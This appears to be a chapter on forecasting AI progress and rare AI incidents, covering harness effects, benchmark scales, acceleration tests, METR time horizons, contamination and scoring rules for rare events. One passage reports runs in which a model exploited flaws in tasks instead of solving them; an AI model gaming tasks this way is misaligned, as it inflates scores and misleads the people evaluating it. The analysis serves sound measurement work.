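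Once a technique exists, a forecaster can measure its benefit on current models and extrapolate. Ruan and colleagues report doing this successfully for step-by-step reasoning and for *self-consistency*, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. Their method can't predict the benefit of a technique that nobody has invented.

Much of the recent progress depends on what happens after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and returns the results to it. The paper also describes a growing role for learning while the model is in use.

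The ten-step task shows how much a harness can matter. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. If a harness detects every failed step and lets the model try once more, and the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds 96% of the time. The model then completes the task 66% of the time, although its parameters haven't changed. Raising the model's success rate at each step from 80% to 95% without the harness would bring a smaller gain.

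A forecast of a capability gain should therefore state the tools, training methods and computation per task it assumes. A forecaster who has measured success at each step can easily calculate in advance what retries or a better tool for the hardest step would add. The gain from retries will often be smaller than in this example, because a model that fails a step once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

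## Detecting and extrapolating jumps in benchmark records

Developers can look for an ability that has yet to appear by training small models or fine-tuning weak ones. Outsiders usually have only published scores from which to judge whether progress has sped up and how far it will go. A single benchmark helps little, because its scores stay near zero until models can do some of its tasks and then often bunch near 100% within a year or two.

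### One scale from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to join many short records into one long one. Its formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these values together by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with each of them.

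The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark, to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on three hypothetical benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
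|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 1.7% |

The same gain in ability does not show on the first benchmark, which has reached *saturation*, but looks like a jump on the second. On the third, a forecaster would see both models fail.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index reduces each model to one number, which hides some differences. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models so far score close to zero on them.

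A claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the index's scale. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals between scores. Another scale could rank every model in the same order and still turn a straight line into a curve.

### A test for acceleration

The same researchers built a test for sudden accelerations. It fits two connected straight lines to the abilities of the best models over time, placing the break where the fit is best, and flags an acceleration if the second line is more than twice as steep as the first.

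In simulated records with moderate noise, and with every model accelerating, the test detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The test also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulated records that had no acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and the test catches 90% of real doublings. An alarm would raise the forecaster's estimate to only 21%. The researchers recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation. The web version of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, whereas the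 test assumes a single break.

On real scores, the test placed a break in April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, so the increase was slightly too small to trigger an alarm.

### Why the break date matters

The two connected lines are a simple case of *segmented regression*:

score = a + b × t + c × max(t − τ, 0)

Here τ is the break date, b is the slope before it and b + c is the slope after it. The analyst fits a, b and c for every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The changepoint methods described earlier find shifts in an incident rate in much the same way.

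If the analyst fixes τ in advance, an ordinary significance test on c has its stated false-alarm rate. But a noisy straight line nearly always has a stretch that looks like a bend, and a search over dates will find it. With 17 evenly spaced points and independent, normally distributed errors, searching for a break anywhere in the middle 80% of the period can raise the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to as much as about 24%. The analyst can correct for this by simulating many straight-line records with the same noise, repeating the whole search on each, and counting how often the best break improves the fit as much as it did in the real record.

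Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. Epoch took the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or by 85%.

The two-line model was better than a single line by 5.2 points on the Akaike information criterion and 3.4 on the Bayesian information criterion. Both count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date found by searching. Under the assumptions above, an improvement of this size has a p-value of about 0.7% if the date was fixed in advance, but up to about 4% after allowing for the search. Real scores also violate those assumptions. An AI model enters the record only by beating the previous best, and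 the errors aren't independent because all the scores come from one joint fit.

The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. The Rosetta Stone test found a break in the same month, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two analyses share a method and much of their data.

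Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a better test, which fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record, measures how well each predicts the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysis can't establish a growth rate.

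The fourth measure is based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

Splitting the record by type of model removes the need to search for the date when the trend changed, because the change comes from how developers built the models. It also gives a forecaster a reason to prefer the recent slope. Epoch AI estimates that slope at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

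### A step or a steeper slope

A jump can raise the level once or change the rate of growth from then on. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year. Two years after the change, it will be 40 points above its earlier level if it jumped 10 points once, or 60 points above if its growth rate doubled. Just after the change, both explanations can fit the same few scores.

This problem arose with Anthropic's models in 2026. In November, METR published an assessment of the company's progress that used internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The first section's comparison of just two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, gave a factor of 2.7.

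TheZvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Scores from unreleased models suggest faster progress. Outsiders can't check this properly because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

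### Three forecasts from one table

METR's time horizon measures ability in working time, which is easier to interpret than index points. METR finds or estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

where s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

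METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. A forecaster who extends any of these trends from Opus 4.5 calculates

future horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days / doubling time)

| Trend since | Doubling time | After 134 days | After one year |
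|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 8.6 hours | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 11 hours | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | 93 hours |

After a year, the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, though the two differ only in the year the trend starts. As with base rates, forecasters have to choose between more data and more recent data.

Each forecast also has its own uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so the one-year forecast of 37 hours could be anywhere from 26 to 57 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so uncertainty in the starting point could roughly halve or double every figure in the table.

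Mythos came out 134 days after Opus 4.5. METR measured its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is closest to the fastest trend's forecast, but all three forecasts fall within the interval, though the slowest barely does. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, warns that its task set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

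*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecast from when Opus 4.5 still had the longest time horizon. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the researcher already considered their forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

Some of the speed of the fastest trend, the one since 2024, may not carry over to longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold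 increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes progress through the range where difficulty barely rises.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, about a year after the release of Opus 4.5, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

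Before an analyst can use results from the new tasks to judge which of the three January forecasts was best, they need to know how much the change of tasks alone moves the estimates. They can find this by comparing the estimates for models that METR measured on both sets of tasks.

Even an accurate forecast of METR's horizon may be a poor guide to AI performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons are much shorter in OpenAI's data on real tasks inside the company. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, those horizons grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, so both measures can be correct even when they differ.

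### Jumps that come from the test

A score can jump because the test changed. METR's January update replaced some tasks and added others, which raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models had not changed, but the older ones now looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, so the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

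How cheating is scored can matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year of progress even at the fastest of the three doubling times.

A real jump and an artificial one can occur together, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, has a standard harness for testing models.

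| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at the benchmark's release | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first three rows are the fair comparison, and they show very fast improvement. Scores had been flat in the spring, so a forecaster then had no upward trend to extrapolate. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

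The last row is for the same model on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none.

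Better models thus added 62 percentage points between March and September, and the change of harness added 37. In log-odds, the scale behind the Rosetta Stone formula, the harness added more: 6.4, compared with 5.8 from better models. Log-odds are very sensitive near 100%, so a forecaster shouldn't read much into that difference, but which change was bigger does depend on the scale.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected Sol's results. If those settings tripled the 7.8%, the fair comparison for Astra would be about 23%, and the progress between the two models would still be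 large.

Other harnesses may have similar effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard test. This is a software maker's claim about its own product, but it fits the pattern. If it is right, anyone with suitable software could already get most of the needed ability in July, before the standard scores showed it.

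*Contamination* raises scores in a different way. If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, it may recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. Its score will be

0.25 + 0.75 × 40% = 55%

The next model might memorise half of the test questions and score 70% with no gain in ability. Questions that the tester keeps private, or writes after the model's training ended, give a better estimate of its ability.

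When a benchmark is saturated, with the best models all scoring near 100%, its scores no longer show further progress, and a forecaster may mistake the flat line for a slowdown. Scores can also level off below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. When testers switch to a harder benchmark, differences between models that the old one had hidden for several years can appear at once.

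To check for most of these artefacts, the tester should run at least one older model under the new conditions whenever the tasks, harness or scoring rule changes. If the old model's score rises as much as the new one's, the jump came from the test. To check for contamination, the tester needs new questions instead.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster who wants a base rate for large jumps can look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate:

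size of jump = (new value − value the trend predicted) / earlier yearly progress

Grace (2020) examined 37 technological trends and reported ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that each brought between ten and a hundred years.

These numbers can't be used directly as a base rate. The researchers searched for discontinuous technologies, so the collection is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar trends.

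*A prior for technological discontinuities* examines a list of 50 technologies and finds that 12 had a big discontinuity. Its author guesses that a third of these would pass the closer checks AI Impacts used, which leaves 4 in 50, and thinks even this may be too high. This is a rate per technology, so converting it to a yearly rate requires the length of each technology's record. Assuming, for illustration, that each record covers 100 years, four jumps in 5,000 years of combined records is one per 1,250 years, or about a 0.1% chance per technology per year.

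By this measure, recent jumps in AI are small. Mythos scored about 10 index points above the earlier trend, or about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. A century of progress at that rate would be more than 1,600 points. The comparison is a little unfair because AI improves so quickly that even a year's progress at once could catch a developer or regulator unprepared. For planning, counting jumps of six months or a year in AI's own record may be more useful, although that record is short.

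### How panels of forecasters did

Instead of fitting a line, a forecaster can ask people for predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with questions about AI and later compared the answers with what happened. Three questions were about how well models would do by mid-2025 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

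On average, AI experts gave a probability of about 25% to the results that models later achieved. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, gave about 10%. For an Olympiad gold by 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Both groups underestimated progress, and the group with the better general forecasting record underestimated it by more. But the four questions are far from independent, since one unexpected improvement in mathematical reasoning would affect at least two of them. A forecaster could raise a panel's estimates to correct for this underestimation, but the size of the correction would be based on a single three-year period in which progress happened to be fast.

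## Scoring forecasts of events that seldom happen

Panel forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly easy to check, because new models reached those scores within three years. Forecasts of rare incidents get much less feedback. If one forecaster puts the chance of a serious break-in next month at 0.1% and another says it can't happen, the month will probably pass without one. Scoring their forecasts can distinguish the two only over many such months.

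### Two scores for a rare event

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both scores, and both are *proper scoring rules*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. OpenAI's preregistered test of its replay forecasts used the logarithmic score.

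*AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a baseline Brier score of 0.25, which is what someone gets by saying 50% every time. That baseline is far too easy to beat when events are rare. If an event happens on one occasion in 100, always forecasting 0% earns an average score of 0.01, which is much better than 0.25 but takes no skill.

When the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

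The first term is the same for every forecaster, so their scores differ only in the second. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, forecasting the true probability scores better than forecasting "never" by 0.001², or one millionth, per occasion. The table shows total scores for 1,000 occasions on which the event happens once.

| Forecast | Total Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
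| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9990 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9998 | 9.3 |
| Never | 1.0000 | Infinite |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0800 | 14.6 |

The two scores rank the last two rows differently. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that the Brier score ranks "never" above any forecast more than twice the true probability. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so its penalty for "never" is unlimited if the event occurs. They suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous.

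Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and good forecasts elsewhere can't make up for it. An organiser can avoid this by setting a minimum forecast in advance, but the choice of minimum matters because it determines the penalty for such a miss. With a minimum of one in a million, the penalty would be 13.8.

### How many occasions a comparison needs

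The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the odds that the data give in favour of one over the other. Suppose one says 1 in 1,000 and the other says 1 in 10,000. Each event multiplies the odds in favour of the higher forecast by ten, adding ln 10, or 2.303. Each occasion without an event subtracts 0.0009. If the higher forecast is right, the average gain per occasion is

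0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.0009 = 0.0014

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0, so reaching them takes about 2,100 occasions on average, during which about two events occur. With monthly forecasts of a single system, this would take 175 years.

Even then, the result may mislead. If the higher rate is true, there is a 12% chance of no events in 2,100 occasions, and the evidence would then favour the wrong forecaster by nearly 7 to 1. If the lower rate is true, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 4,500 occasions on average.

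Forecasts that are closer together take longer to tell apart. Distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000 at the same odds takes about 6,900 occasions, with about seven events. Serafini and colleagues applied a stricter standard to this pair, requiring an exact confidence interval for the score difference to exclude zero. With 10,000 occasions, the Brier score favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred. That forecast predicts an average of ten, so even if it were exactly right, the test would favour it only about 21% of the time.

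More data won't help if the scoring rule is improper. Serafini and colleagues studied a gambling score, used by seismologists, in which each forecaster's reward depends on the others' forecasts. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and each forecaster bets separately against a reference forecast of 0.004. A forecast of zero then gets a better expected score than the correct forecast, because it is further from a reference that is too high. AI forecasting contests could create the same incentive if they reward people for how far they beat a crude model, unless the reward is simply the forecaster's score minus the model's under a proper rule.

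### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In the days before it, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake in the area was around one in 1,000. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. The one-in-1,000 forecast may have been good, but a single earthquake couldn't show that it was.

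*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened rewards those who always predict disaster. In the paper's simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

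| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part dominates, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases.

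Giving extra weight to the disasters, instead of discarding the other cases, creates the same problem. If the score counts w times as much whenever the event happens, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer q but

w × q / (w × q + 1 − q)

With a true probability of one in 1,000 and a weight of 1,000, a forecaster would do best by saying 50%.

The remedy is to choose in advance which range of outcomes matters and to score every occasion on that range. *Threshold-weighted scoring* does this for forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of incidents in a month:

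score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The score remains proper because the weight w(z) depends on the threshold z rather than the outcome. To concentrate on high counts, an analyst can set w(z) to 1 when z is at or above a chosen count and to 0 when it is below.

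For example, an analyst might care only about months with more than five incidents. Because incident counts are whole numbers, the integral becomes a sum of Brier scores for the questions "more than five?", "more than six?" and so on. Suppose a careful forecaster always gives probabilities of 10%, 4% and 1% for more than five, six and seven incidents, and an alarmist always gives 90%, 80% and 70%. Both rule out more than eight.

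| Month | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Seven incidents | 1.73 | 0.54 |
| Two incidents | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Total for one month with seven and nine with two | 1.84 | 18.0 |

The alarmist scores best in the bad month but loses by a wide margin overall, because the nine quiet months also count. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, threshold weighting also ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

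In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues found that when the threshold was extreme, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the better forecaster more often than tests based on weighted scores. They explain this with a standard theorem that a test based on the likelihood ratio is the most powerful one when one of two fully specified forecasts is true. Weighting is therefore useful for expressing which errors matter, but it doesn't make up for having too few incidents.

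Analysts can also safely group occasions by the forecast probability, because forecasters choose it before they know the outcome. Forecasts of 10% are *calibrated* if incidents follow 10% of them.

### When underestimates cost more

For some tests, researchers know the true probability and want to score the estimate directly. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss for this purpose and used it in their comparison of methods for rare model outputs. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

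loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The factor (t − q) makes the loss grow as the estimate moves away from the truth. The other factor, the weight function, is largest near zero, so it penalizes errors towards zero more heavily. The parameter α controls how much more. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has roughly the same loss as one ten times too high, and when α is larger, the low estimate has the greater loss. Setting α and ε to zero gives half the squared error.

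The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when a method returns an estimate of zero. Without it, the weight at zero would be infinite, and the loss would be too when α is 1.5 or 2. The next table sets ε to one hundredth of the true probability and scales the losses so that they don't depend on q.

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.7 | 6.0 |
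| Zero | 16.4 | 95.4 |

The penalty for zero depends heavily on ε. If ε were ten times smaller, the last figure would be about 993, so a tester should fix ε before seeing any estimates.

To combine results for many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α − 2 − γ). When γ is 0, a tenfold error counts about equally whether the event has a probability of one in 100,000 or one in a billion. When γ is 1, the same error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times rarer.

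These settings can change which method ranks first. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. With α at 1.5, their average losses are 2.9 and 1.4, so the second method wins. With α at 2, they are 1.4 and 3.0, so the first wins. Raising α in the same way moved Quadratic Logit Decomposition ahead of multilevel splitting in the comparison described earlier. Because Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the rarest events most, raising γ with α at 2 narrowed its lead, but it still ranked first.

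For every setting of α, the loss on a single event is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability. A high α favours methods that err by overestimating, but it gives no reason to inflate an estimate already known to be right.

### Forecasts and safety margins

A deliberately high number can still be the right basis for a decision. Suppose a company expects three incidents next month, following a Poisson distribution, and must decide how many to prepare for. If each incident beyond its capacity costs nine times as much as each unit of unused capacity, it should prepare for five, the smallest number with at least a 90% chance of being enough.

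The forecast is still three, and the other two are a safety margin. If the forecaster reports only "five", the operations team may take it for the expected number and add its own margin. The same rule gives eight for an average of five, so the company would pay for the margin twice. Anyone who checked the forecasts later would also find them consistently too high, and couldn't tell whether the forecaster had misjudged the risk or been cautious on purpose.

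Release decisions should also keep the forecast separate from the safety margin. A developer whose model passed every test can reasonably base the decision on the upper bound from the rule of three, but that bound isn't a forecast of how many failures users will see. A report should give the estimate, its uncertainty, the margin and the consequences of error that justify the margin, so that readers who face different consequences can choose their own margin.

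### Fair backtests

Waiting for enough rare events can take years, so researchers often *backtest* a method by applying it to past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The method should learn only from data before each forecast date and be tested on later data. A random split would put reports of the same wave of attacks in both the training and test data.

The forecaster must also see only what was available on the forecast date. For incident counts, that means using a snapshot of the database from that date, without later reports. This restriction is harder to enforce for AI forecasters, which may have read about the outcome in training or may find it through a search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-restricted search that still returned an article on the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only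 because of the events of 6 January 2021.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. If a company closes, it will rarely appear in later news, so people who write test questions from that news will rarely ask about its results for the following year, even though forecasters working before the closure could reasonably have faced many such questions. Similarly, if researchers write questions from the entries in an incident database, nearly every answer will be yes, and an AI system that always predicts an incident will score well.

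These problems have affected published results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes an AI system that had a Brier score of about 0.10 in a backtest on 177 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. Wrong dates on search results may have given the system access to news published after the forecast dates.

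Every test also needs a simple baseline, such as the past rate or a forecast of no change. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public but didn't beat simple algorithms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Researchers should define the event and choose the grader before making forecasts, since either can change the score. A survey at the end of 2024 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April, so nobody could score the answers.

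A large set of questions may provide much less evidence than its size suggests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a tournament with 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random errors would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Correlated outcomes reduce the evidence further. If 20 questions ask about break-ins that could all result from one flaw, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect makes them equivalent to about two independent questions. When one event would settle all of them, they should count as a single test. Forecasts for overlapping periods also share outcomes. For example, two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart have eleven months in common.

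### Scored forecasts of AI incidents

Scored forecasts of AI incidents are scarce. One clear case is a single Metaculus question, in which the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. The community gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001, which is nearly perfect but is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. A 10% forecast would have scored 0.01, and the outcome favours 1% over 10% by odds of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 independent questions like this one, all with the answer no.

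The survey with the persuasion question provides a slightly larger record, although of official risk levels rather than incidents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median forecasts of its 421 participants. OpenAI raised its risk level in all three other categories.

| Category | Median forecast of a rise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
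| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.26 |

Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions about one company's decisions are too few to show whether the participants had any skill. Their median forecasts were close to the final results on most of the survey's five benchmarks.

Larger archives mix many subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's scores for 38 near-term questions from its 2022 tournament, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, left an archive of 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy. A researcher could search it for questions about AI incidents and score the crowd's forecasts against a simple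 base rate. The 177 questions used to backtest the AI system were also general, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict AI incidents.

The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which is still open, requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The median forecast from 135 forecasters was 75%. If such an event happens, Metaculus can score the question at once, but it can't score a "no" until 2032. Scoring forecasters on such questions before the deadlines therefore counts only the events that happened, which recreates the forecaster's dilemma. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using a question only when every possible answer could already be confirmed.
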